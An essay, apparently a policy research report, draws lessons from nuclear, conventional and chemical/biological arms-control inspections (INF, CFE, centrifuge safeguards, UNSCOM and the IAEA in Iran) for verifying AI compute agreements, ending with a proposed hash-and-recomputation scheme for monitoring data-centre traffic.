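The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all (Reagan Library, 1987). Inspectors could use them only at sites on an agreed list. The quota fell as there was less to inspect, since both sides had to destroy all these missiles within three years, and after that inspectors mainly checked that nobody had brought the old bases back into use.

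Each government could also post up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories for 13 years. Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Their job was harder because the factory there had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters. According to an official American history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main difference was the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25, which also had a third stage.

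The inspectors had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside a sealed tube, and the Soviets wanted them to learn nothing else about one of their newest missiles. The Americans could not enter the factory. They patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, and watched the exits. The inspection protocol, which the Federation reproduces, let them weigh and measure every vehicle that came out. If a vehicle was too small or too light to hold a banned missile, they had to let it go. If it was big enough but the Soviets said it held no such missile, they had to prove it. If it did hold a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and X-ray it. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

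The two governments also limited the inspectors' tools. On most visits to other sites, the hosts took any photographs themselves, using an instant camera that made one print for each side. A later agreement, the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, covered devices that could do more than the treaty required. If the inspectors could not persuade their escorts that such a device was appropriate, they could not bring it to the site, and both team leaders sent their views home in writing.

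The two posts used different equipment. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones in Utah, where the inspectors measured vehicles with a striped pole. Life at Votkinsk was fairly confined. Phyllis Sanders, the post's nurse, wrote in a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, which the Soviets often refused.

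### The argument over the X-ray machine

The Americans declared their X-ray machine, CargoScan, ready in early 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the storage of its data on magnetic tape. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried that it might reveal design details. That worry was reasonable, because a machine built to measure one length can record much more, and analysts can study the tape for years.

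On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides guarded it in a nearby building for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister at the American commander's request, and the inspectors shone torches inside and saw the three stages of an SS-25. That railcar and two others left that day without being scanned. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Moscow, but according to Lifflander, the Americans recorded the incident as an "ambiguity", which was less serious than a violation. Experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant and changed the procedures without weakening the measurement the treaty required. By the end of the month the Americans were scanning railcars.

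It helped that the treaty also let inspectors open a canister, so they could learn what they needed to know about that missile while their governments argued about the machine. Relations were also improving in 1990, and both governments wanted the treaty to work. An AI agreement between suspicious rivals would need a similar fallback even more, because a dispute over one monitoring device could otherwise leave a data centre unchecked for weeks.

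The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons kept the post at Votkinsk and added one at a missile plant in Ukraine, as the American general Govan told reporters. START inspectors also counted the warheads on selected missiles, but the hosts could first cover the warheads to hide their design. In 2005, however, the State Department complained that some Russian covers made the warheads hard to count. Inspectors and hosts therefore need to agree on the dimensions of covers, as well as the resolution of cameras.

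Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty and START, though some failures may have gone undetected. He also notes that each of these systems followed a weaker one. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, which mattered more to them. This pattern is encouraging for anyone who wants to begin an AI agreement with chip counts.

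INF inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). American intelligence had found the missile. Ten more visits a year to listed sites probably would not have found it, because a new missile need not go near an old base.

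### Searching for tanks

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 countries signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Armies can hide tanks in a forest, so inspectors needed access to sites that countries had not declared.

Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* (1990), once the arms reductions were complete, each country had to accept a yearly quota of inspections equal to 15% of its number of military units and depots. Up to 23% of those inspections could be challenges. A country with 200 units and depots would therefore receive up to 30 inspections a year, of which about seven could be challenges. No single rival could use more than half the quota.

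For a challenge inspection, inspectors named an area of at most 65 square kilometres, with no two points more than 16 kilometres apart, and could search it for up to 24 hours. Since 65 square kilometres is only about 1/5,500 of Germany's area, this right was of little use without satellite pictures or a tip about where to look.

The host could also refuse an inspection, and had two hours to decide, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*. If it refused, it had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty. The refusal did not count against the inspection quota, and the inspectors could immediately name another area. A host could protect one secret site this way, but repeated refusals would have looked bad.

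Inside the area, the rules on secrets depended mostly on size. Inspectors had no right to enter rooms that people could reach only through ordinary doors up to two metres wide. They lost little by this, because a battle tank doesn't fit through such a door. The host could also cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors away from covered objects, small containers and places it called sensitive, but it had to say whether any of these held weapons limited by the treaty and, if so, how many and of what type. The INF Treaty had a similar size rule for containers too small to hold a missile.

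Size rules would be nearly useless in a data centre. A rack of AI chips fits through an ordinary door, and a drive holding a copy of a model fits in a pocket. Negotiators would have to find some other large or conspicuous feature of a violation, such as its power supply or the cabling between thousands of chips.

Governments did use challenge inspections under the CFE treaty. The United States made 44 inspections in the treaty's first 120 days, and the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations* lists one of them, in Belarus, as a challenge. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever made one. The most likely explanation is that a government could make a CFE challenge without accusing the host of anything. Challenges were part of an ordinary annual quota, inspectors did not have to state a suspicion, and the host could decline without breaking the treaty.

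Most of the recorded disputes were over the boundaries of declared sites. When American inspectors arrived at Praslavice in the Czech Republic in July 1993, their hosts gave them a site map that showed only one tank regiment's compound and left out the rest of the military facility. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*, the team leader recorded an ambiguity and finished the visit. Russian hosts had taken a similar position.

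As with Open Skies, a dispute about territory damaged the treaty more than anything inspectors saw. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control* describes how NATO members refused to ratify an updated version until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Moldova and Georgia. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally left in 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Formally Quits Post-Cold War Arms Treaty With Europe* (2023).

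### Two hours to open the centrifuge hall

Inspecting uranium enrichment plants is the closest precedent for inspecting a data centre full of trade secrets. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs usually use about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the percentage by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges connected by pipes. An operator who rearranged the pipes could make bomb material with the same machines, so inspectors want to see the centrifuge hall. But a visit could reveal the centrifuges' design, which is commercially valuable and would help another country build a bomb.

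*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, particularly over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach to inspecting gas centrifuge enrichment plants for more than a decade. The United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, which had or were developing centrifuge technology, worked one out with the inspectorates between 1980 and 1983.

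Inspectors do most of the work outside the hall, by weighing and sampling the cylinders of uranium that go in and come out. Suppose a plant takes in F tonnes of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), and the operator declares that it produces fuel at 4% and waste at 0.25%. The uranium-235 must balance, so the amount of fuel is

P = F × (0.711 − 0.25) / (4 − 0.25).

For 100 tonnes of uranium, that gives 12.3 tonnes of fuel and 87.7 tonnes of waste. Inspectors can calculate this without seeing a centrifuge, and if the cylinders contain noticeably less, the operator has to explain the shortfall.

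Inspection from outside the centrifuge hall would not reveal uranium that the operator brought in secretly, or pipes rearranged to enrich uranium beyond the declared level. The six countries negotiating the inspection rules therefore agreed to let inspectors into the hall unannounced four to 12 times a year, depending on the plant's size. The operator has to admit them within two hours of a request. Two hours is enough to put away drawings or cover a dismantled centrifuge, but the negotiators judged it too short to undo illegal pipework. Inspectors follow an agreed route and look mainly at the pipes and valves, while the centrifuge casings hide the most commercially sensitive parts. In the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also began wiping surfaces for uranium particles, which can show that a plant has enriched beyond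 its declared level.

Brazil tested the limits of this arrangement in 2004. Its navy had developed the centrifuges for a new commercial plant at Resende, and the government put them behind panels, saying it was protecting Brazilian technology. The IAEA wanted to be sure that no hidden pipe ran behind the panels. Some outsiders suspected Brazil was hiding a design copied from abroad, and American officials feared that Iran would demand the same treatment. After months of talks, Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves around them. The plant opened in 2006.

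This compromise was sensible because the inspectors needed to know where the uranium went, and they could learn most of that from the pipes. The case also showed that a host can reopen the terms of access years after other countries have settled them. An AI company with an unusual chip layout could make the same argument as Brazil, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether it was protecting an invention or hiding a violation.

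Some AI checks closely resemble this one. If an agreement allowed a site to run inference but not large training runs, inspectors could look at the cables between groups of chips much as the IAEA looks at pipes. They could arrive a few times a year at two hours' notice, which is far too little time to recable thousands of chips. They could follow an agreed route, with every screen turned off.

The comparison fails for rules about what the chips compute. The electricity a data centre takes in matches the heat it gives off whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers. An operator can end a forbidden job in seconds, so two hours' notice is far too long, and wiping surfaces for traces afterwards would reveal nothing. Covering a rack of chips, as a casing covers a centrifuge to hide its design, would not stop anyone from copying a model's weights.

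The six countries were also friendly with one another, and all of them wanted to keep centrifuge designs from everyone else. Washington and Beijing have no such common interest. The worst known leak of those designs came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took them home to Pakistan, rather than from an inspector. AI companies probably also have more to fear from their own employees than from occasional escorted visitors, but inspections would add to the risk they already accept from employees.

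In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. One equivalent is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states must submit. Krawec rates this as hard to introduce now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. A public database of news, patents and chip shipments would be easier, since it needs nobody's permission and exposes nothing secret.

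### The visits to drug companies

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet Union had kept a germ weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the American and British governments wanted to know whether it had ended. Under the agreement, visitors would have unrestricted access to civilian sites and could take samples, conduct interviews and record video. They were supposed to respect commercial secrets, but the three countries had yet to agree on the principles for doing so, and they postponed the rules for military sites.

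American and British teams visited Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994 and left with more questions. Russian teams then made return visits, including to premises of the American drug company Pfizer. One of these was in Indiana, where the US Army had built a germ weapons plant during the Second World War. Pfizer had broken no rule and had nothing to gain from seeing a Russian laboratory. The three governments never agreed on how to visit military sites, which mattered most, and the visits stopped.

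The experience made American drug companies more hostile to inspections just as governments began negotiating a protocol to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. The companies particularly feared sampling. A microbe that produces a drug may have taken years to develop, and a visitor who carried away a few cells on a swab could grow more. Drug plants resemble AI companies more than centrifuge halls do in this respect, because the sample can be the product itself.

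The protocol's drafters tried to meet these objections by giving the host two weeks' notice of routine visits and letting it decide how much to show. But those concessions made it less likely that a visit would uncover a violation. The negotiations collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft in July 2001. He said it would not give real confidence that countries were complying and would still put national security and business secrets at risk.

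Trade secrets were only part of the reason the United States objected to the protocol. That September, *The New York Times* revealed secret American research on defences against germ weapons, some of which the government might have had to declare under the protocol. It is hard to say how much each concern mattered. America's allies, which had their own drug industries, were willing to continue with the draft, and British practice visits had suggested that companies could protect their secrets if they prepared. So the United States probably objected less to what inspectors had to see than to how little it thought it would get in return.

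### Who does the inspecting

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 verification provisions in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. An international institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time in multilateral treaties and 4.9% of the time in bilateral ones. The researchers think institutions make large numbers of inspections easier to organise and produce findings that are harder to dismiss as political. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need a new inspectorate, and want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically.

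The researchers must have calculated the percentages from provisions, since no share of 33 or fewer treaties comes to 4.9%. A treaty with many provisions therefore counts many times. The CFE Treaty shows that a few dozen countries can inspect one another if they have inspection quotas and a way to divide them up.

The study gets some historical details slightly wrong. It describes thirty Americans at Votkinsk watching every truck for 13 years in case it carried an SS-20. Thirty was the maximum, and the first team had 24 people. The inspectors did check trucks, but the missiles left by rail. Monitoring under the INF Treaty did last 13 years, although Americans stayed there under START until 2009.

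Article XV of the CFE Treaty forbids its members to interfere with one another's satellites and other national technical means, or to conceal weapons from them. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty has a similar ban on interference. Both treaties are multilateral, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a more important mistake when they say that they found such bans only in bilateral treaties and that a multilateral AI treaty with one would be novel. Negotiators who wanted to protect satellite observation of data centres could copy either text.

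The study also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. It suggests making continuous monitoring the main check on AI, with visits as a backup. The sites may explain the difference more than the inspectors do, since the IAEA mostly monitors civilian plants, while the superpowers were monitoring each other's missiles. Governments may accept a camera in a power station that they would refuse in a weapons factory, and many now see their largest data centres as somewhere between the two.

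## When were inspectors accused of spying, and what changed?

Governments often trust an international inspectorate more than inspectors sent by a rival. But an inspectorate may have to borrow experts, equipment and intelligence from governments, and in Iraq in the 1990s the United States used this help to spy. American officials confirmed much of the story. Iran now accuses the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, of letting Iranian secrets reach Israel and the United States, but has published no proof that outsiders could verify. In both countries, inspectors lost access to the sites that mattered most.

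### What UNSCOM could do, and what it destroyed

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, and gave the IAEA the same task for Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq accepted the terms as part of the ceasefire.

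Few inspectors have ever had powers as wide as those of the UN inspectors in Iraq. A UN review panel said they had full and free access, at any time, to every site, document and person they thought they might need (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). They could arrive without notice, take samples, install cameras and fly over the country. Iraq had no vote on who the inspectors were and no right to inspect anyone in return.

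Iraq cheated from the start. A United Nations report of January 1999 records Iraq's admission that it had limited its disclosures to keep substantial prohibited weapons. Iraq also secretly destroyed large quantities of these weapons, so inspectors could not count them, and it hid the full extent of its biological programme until 1995.

The inspections still achieved a great deal. According to the Amorim panel, UNSCOM destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. It oversaw or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, filled and unfilled, and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. It also had Al Hakam destroyed, which was Iraq's main biological weapons factory. The IAEA had removed all weapon-usable nuclear material by February 1994. The panel concluded that the bulk of the banned programmes was gone, but that gaps remained, especially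 on biological weapons.

### Borrowed intelligence

UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. It had no intelligence section, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999). In 1992 it asked governments for help, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane and crew and gave it satellite photographs. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1997, said at least 40 other countries had also contributed. Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

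The arrangement changed after August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The units that moved the weapons around also guarded Saddam and his palaces. UNSCOM decided to listen to those units' radios. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply scanners, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. The British deciphered the recordings and found 99% of the material useless.

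By the end of 1997 Butler thought the backpacks were too dangerous. In March 1998 American operatives entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and hid automatic listening devices there. The devices used a satellite link to send what they picked up to the Maryland headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency, where computers searched it for key words.

This change gave Washington control of the information, though it probably looked like a technical improvement. Inspectors with a scanner at least knew what they had recorded. Now the recordings went straight to the US government, which was trying to overthrow Saddam, and it chose what to send back. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington gave Butler and his American deputy the portion relevant to disarmament and kept other material. UNSCOM could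 not check what that other material contained.

### The palaces

Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and it tried to choose which of them could work there. In the autumn of 1997 it expelled the Americans, and UNSCOM withdrew most of the others in protest. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team led by Ritter, complaining that Americans and Britons dominated it. It also refused to open eight "presidential sites", which together contained about a thousand buildings.

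The United States and Britain prepared to bomb Iraq. In February Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad and negotiated a compromise. Iraq promised unrestricted access everywhere, but senior diplomats appointed by Annan would accompany the inspectors at the eight sites. The inspectors would also respect Iraq's security, sovereignty and dignity. The diplomats were a sensible safeguard because they gave Iraq witnesses who did not work for UNSCOM.

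The visits took place that spring without serious incident, but they produced almost no evidence because Iraq had already cleared the buildings. The inspectors found hardly any documents or computers. The arrangement established a right of entry, but it did nothing about the listening devices, which American operatives had installed that March.

Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August and monitoring on 31 October. The UN pulled its staff out on 16 December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back.

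### What each side said

Three weeks later, on 6 January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe*, relying on sources in Annan's office, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping to learn about Saddam's security services. They also reported that this information had helped Washington choose targets for the December strikes.

American officials confirmed the eavesdropping but said they had done it at UNSCOM's request. They blamed Iraq for having the same units guard both the regime and the weapons. They conceded to TIME that the devices had recorded details about possible bombing targets, though one official said this had "helped us only moderately". Another asked, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" An agency that hears something useful to its own government will keep that information unless someone else holds the recordings.

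Butler was blunter, according to the *Globe*, as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not." He may not have intended to help American spies, but by the US government's own account, UNSCOM did help them.

A more damaging report followed on 2 March. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the *Post* said that American technicians had hidden antennas in the system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The *Post* reported that from 1996 the antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, without UNSCOM's knowledge, and that the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, all denied knowing about the operation. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman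 would not discuss whether Washington had hidden the operation from UNSCOM. He said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, and that nobody had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to change the regime.

Ritter went further than the newspapers. After resigning in August 1998 and accusing Washington of undermining the inspections, he wrote a book alleging that the CIA had placed covert operators on inspection teams. He claimed that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with one team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised the coup attempt. Ritter knew a good deal first-hand, having obtained the Israeli scanners himself, but according to *The New York Times* he did not offer proof for all of his claims.

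Of these claims, the one about the intercepts is the most certain, because officials admitted that they kept some of them. The hidden antennas are likely but less certain, because the *Post* cited unnamed officials and documents and the government never gave a direct answer. The coup story is only an allegation. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that the first press accounts contradicted one another about which agency had sent people to Iraq and how many had gone. They also wrote that France and Russia had used inspectors as spies.

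Iraq had already ended the inspections when the reports of spying came out, so the scandal didn't cause the breakdown of access. Iraq also had weapons programmes to conceal for much of the decade, so it would have obstructed inspectors who weren't spying too. But the reports made it nearly impossible to revive UNSCOM. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for the commission's abolition.

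### The repairs

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999). The new body kept all of UNSCOM's rights of access, and the review panel had wanted a system that was "if anything, more intrusive". The changes concerned who the inspectors worked for and what happened to their information.

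The table compares UNSCOM's practice with the UN Security Council's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000). The last column assesses the plan.

| Weakness in UNSCOM | Rule in UNMOVIC | What the rule left open |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lent and paid most of the staff | The UN pays staff, who may not take instructions from any government; the chairman must approve any unpaid expert | An employee can still be secretly loyal to a former employer |
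| Intelligence work mixed inspectors with national agencies | One office, besides the chairman, receives intelligence from governments, and the flow is "one-way only" | Staff may tell governments what would interest them, and a question can reveal a lot |
| Iraq saw the teams as American and British | UNMOVIC recruits as widely as possible and trains inspectors in national sensitivities | Few countries have many weapons experts |
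| Governments supplied images and equipment | A unit within UNMOVIC interprets images, and another obtains and maintains equipment | Some images and equipment still come from governments |
| Nobody outside checked how UNSCOM handled intelligence | A college of commissioners meets every three months, and a UN unit carries out internal audits | The plan does not require anyone to trace where information went |

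The last and most serious gap concerns Iraq's complaints about how inspectors behaved. The panel had suggested that the commissioners might consider these complaints, but the plan gave them a broader advisory role and set out no complaints procedure. Iraq could still protest to the Security Council, where the government it was complaining about had a veto.

### UNMOVIC in Iraq

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It relented in the autumn of 2002, as American and British forces gathered nearby. That November the Security Council demanded immediate access to everything, including the presidential sites, overriding the special procedure set for them in 1998. Inspectors worked in Iraq from late November until 18 March 2003 and made more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites.

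Access was much better than under UNSCOM. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, told the Council that Iraq had generally opened sites promptly. His inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that could fly slightly farther than allowed. The threat of invasion did far more to secure this access than the staffing rules did. The rules didn't reassure Saddam either, and in January 2003 he accused the new inspectors of doing intelligence work.

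No scandal like that of 1999 has emerged about UNMOVIC, which is mildly encouraging, but its inspections lasted less than four months. Blix also said later that he suspected the Americans of bugging his office and home, which rules about what staff may hand over would not prevent.

The changes may have improved accuracy more than trust. UNMOVIC followed up tips from intelligence agencies, and Blix said that inspectors found something at only three of the suggested sites, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. He declined to tell the Council that Iraq had such weapons. American investigators found none after the invasion, and in 2005 a presidential commission called the earlier intelligence assessments "dead wrong". Sellström, a former chief inspector with UNSCOM, argues in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that Western intelligence agencies lost their objectivity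 because the West wanted to topple Saddam, and that they fed UNSCOM "never-ending stories of non-compliance". An inspectorate that depends on one side's intelligence may therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if no secrets leak.

### Iran's charge against the IAEA

For well over a decade, Iran has accused the IAEA of leaking information. In September 2012 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation told the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He said explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant in August, and that inspectors had asked to make an unannounced visit the next morning. In June 2025, just before Israel attacked Iran, Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents. These supposedly showed that the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, several of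 whom Israel had killed.

None of this proves a leak. The inspectors' request to visit the morning after an explosion may have been a coincidence, or they may have wanted to see whether the power cut had affected the plant. No independent expert is known to have authenticated the documents. Israel also had other sources, including a large part of Iran's nuclear archive, which its agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has denied that it takes sides. In May 2025, the agency in turn reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents.

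Governments do pass information to the agency. In 2018 Israel publicly named a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, and the following year inspectors took samples there that contained particles of processed uranium. The tip was useful, and the agency checked it with its own evidence. But Iran could see that Israel, its enemy, was helping to decide where inspectors went.

Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran also blamed the agency, because its board had found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel's first strikes. Grossi replied that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb and that its report gave no basis for military action. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation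 with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement within months.

### The position in late 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November, Iran's position was that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president threatened its nuclear sites, according to a confidential agency report described in Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Iran says it will resume its full obligations when conditions permit.

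The agency cannot say what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, so it has missed about 17. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the 2025 attack began. In the three months before the November board meeting, they inspected only the Bushehr power station.

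Iran now makes a more careful argument than its claim about spies. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* quotes an Iranian statement that the United States sits on the agency's board and "will inevitably be informed of" what inspectors find. Iran added that nothing would guarantee that Washington would not use the findings for further attacks. It also pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

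The reward doesn't show that the agency leaks, and it may even suggest that Washington lacks the information it wants. But Iran is right that the board receives the agency's findings, and news agencies had the confidential November report on the day member states received it. Finding that the uranium was in a particular tunnel would reassure the board, but it could also help someone plan an air strike. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts a refusal in this situation, whether or not the inspectors are honest. However, a government that was secretly building a bomb would also refuse and give the same reasons.

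### Confidentiality and the choice of inspectors

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires it to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, except that it may give its board specific information the board needs to apply the agreement. Among staff, only those who need the information for their duties may see it. Staff may not take instructions from governments, and their duty of secrecy continues after they leave.

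These rules are sensible, but they mostly govern the agency's own staff. They cannot control what a government does with a report it lawfully receives. Moscow had a similar worry about Open Skies photographs.

An inspected state can also protect itself by rejecting individual inspectors. The agency needs the state's consent to assign an inspector there, and the state can withdraw that consent later without proving misconduct. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board. This right gives a government some defence against an inspector it suspects of spying, and Iraq had no such right under UNSCOM.

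Iran has also shown how a state can misuse the right to reject inspectors. In September 2023 it withdrew its consent for several experienced inspectors, after the United States and three European governments had criticised it at the agency's board. Grossi said that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of enrichment experts working in the country, and called the step disproportionate and unprecedented. The agreement formally allowed it, so the agency could only protest. A state that can reject anyone at any time can gradually remove the inspectors who know its plants best.

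The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better. A member has 30 days to object to anyone on the list of inspectors and can also object later, but it may not remove anyone from a team once it has been notified of an inspection. A similar rule would suit AI inspections, particularly if it also capped refusals. Few people can judge both training code and hardware, so rejecting six of them might cripple a small inspectorate.

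### Causes of the failures

The best-supported explanation for the accusations is that inspectors depended on a few governments' intelligence. UNSCOM needed help that mainly Western agencies could give, and the American agency that supplied the listening devices also controlled the information they collected. In Iran, the evidence shows only that outside tips have made the IAEA look partial. Nobody has shown that it gave away Iranian secrets in exchange for them.

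The lack of an information audit also mattered in Iraq. If UNSCOM had kept a complete copy of the intercepts, it could at least have seen how much Washington was holding back. It could also have had engineers from several countries take the camera system apart, which might have exposed the antennas. An audit would also help an honest inspectorate, since a record of everyone who opened a file is better evidence than a denial. However, an audit would not have settled Iran's complaint, because the agency is supposed to report its findings to the board.

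It is less clear how much harm the one-sided duties did. Iraq could not threaten to inspect American bases in return, so the United States had little reason to hold back from spying. But UNMOVIC's demands were just as one-sided, and Iraq let its inspectors in. Iran voluntarily joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the treaty's unequal terms, and accepted inspections for decades. Unequal terms seem to cause resentment and remove a restraint on misuse, without making inspections impossible.

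Neither system had a real penalty for a government that misused what inspectors learned. Iraq's only effective response was to shut the inspectors out, which also protected whatever it was hiding. A penalty might have made the US government more careful, but this is mostly a guess because no inspectorate of this kind has tried one. Even a small penalty, such as suspending a government's right to supply staff and equipment, would have given Iraq a remedy short of ending the inspections.

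Better staffing, audits and penalties would not have solved the hardest problem for Iraq and Iran, which was that they were opening their most sensitive sites to an institution reporting to governments that had bombed them and might do so again. An AI agreement between the United States and China would start from a less hostile position, but declaring data centres could raise the same fear of attack.

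## Can monitoring devices check AI training without exposing or controlling it?

An inspector who has read a company's code cannot unlearn it, and the inspections in Iraq showed how easily information can reach the wrong government. Engineers are trying to avoid both problems with devices that check a data centre's work on site and report only a verdict. Most of the parts exist, but nobody has yet shown that a complete system would work against a hostile state. The devices also create another risk, because equipment that can check a chip may also be able to shut it down.

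### From cable to verdict

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out one of the most detailed designs. Cankaya works at MIRI and offers it as a draft for other specialists to correct. Suppose a country has declared that one of its data centres only serves customers, using a model that both governments have approved. The check would go roughly like this:

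1. Small devices on the network cables copy everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. They turn each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string of digits that serves as its fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, but in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
2. The devices send only the hashes to the foreign inspectorate. The operator keeps the traffic, along with a list of the work that produced it, and confirms that the devices sent out nothing else.
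3. Later, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed room in the same building, and cannot substitute other data because the hashes would no longer match.
4. Computers in the room repeat the declared work and compare the results with the recorded traffic. This step is called recomputation.
5. If everything matches, the room sends out a message that the sample passed. Otherwise the message identifies the hashes that failed.

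*If you can't trust then verify* explains that an operator might accept monitoring because the device that receives all the traffic can only calculate hashes, while the computer that can analyse the data is kept in a secure room and receives only a small sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which an auditor can demand the data behind any hash long after the work was done.

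Neither government has to trust the other's computers. The room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and a verdict leaves the room only if all the sets produce the same one. The only parts both sides must be able to inspect are simple, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two.

### How much to recompute

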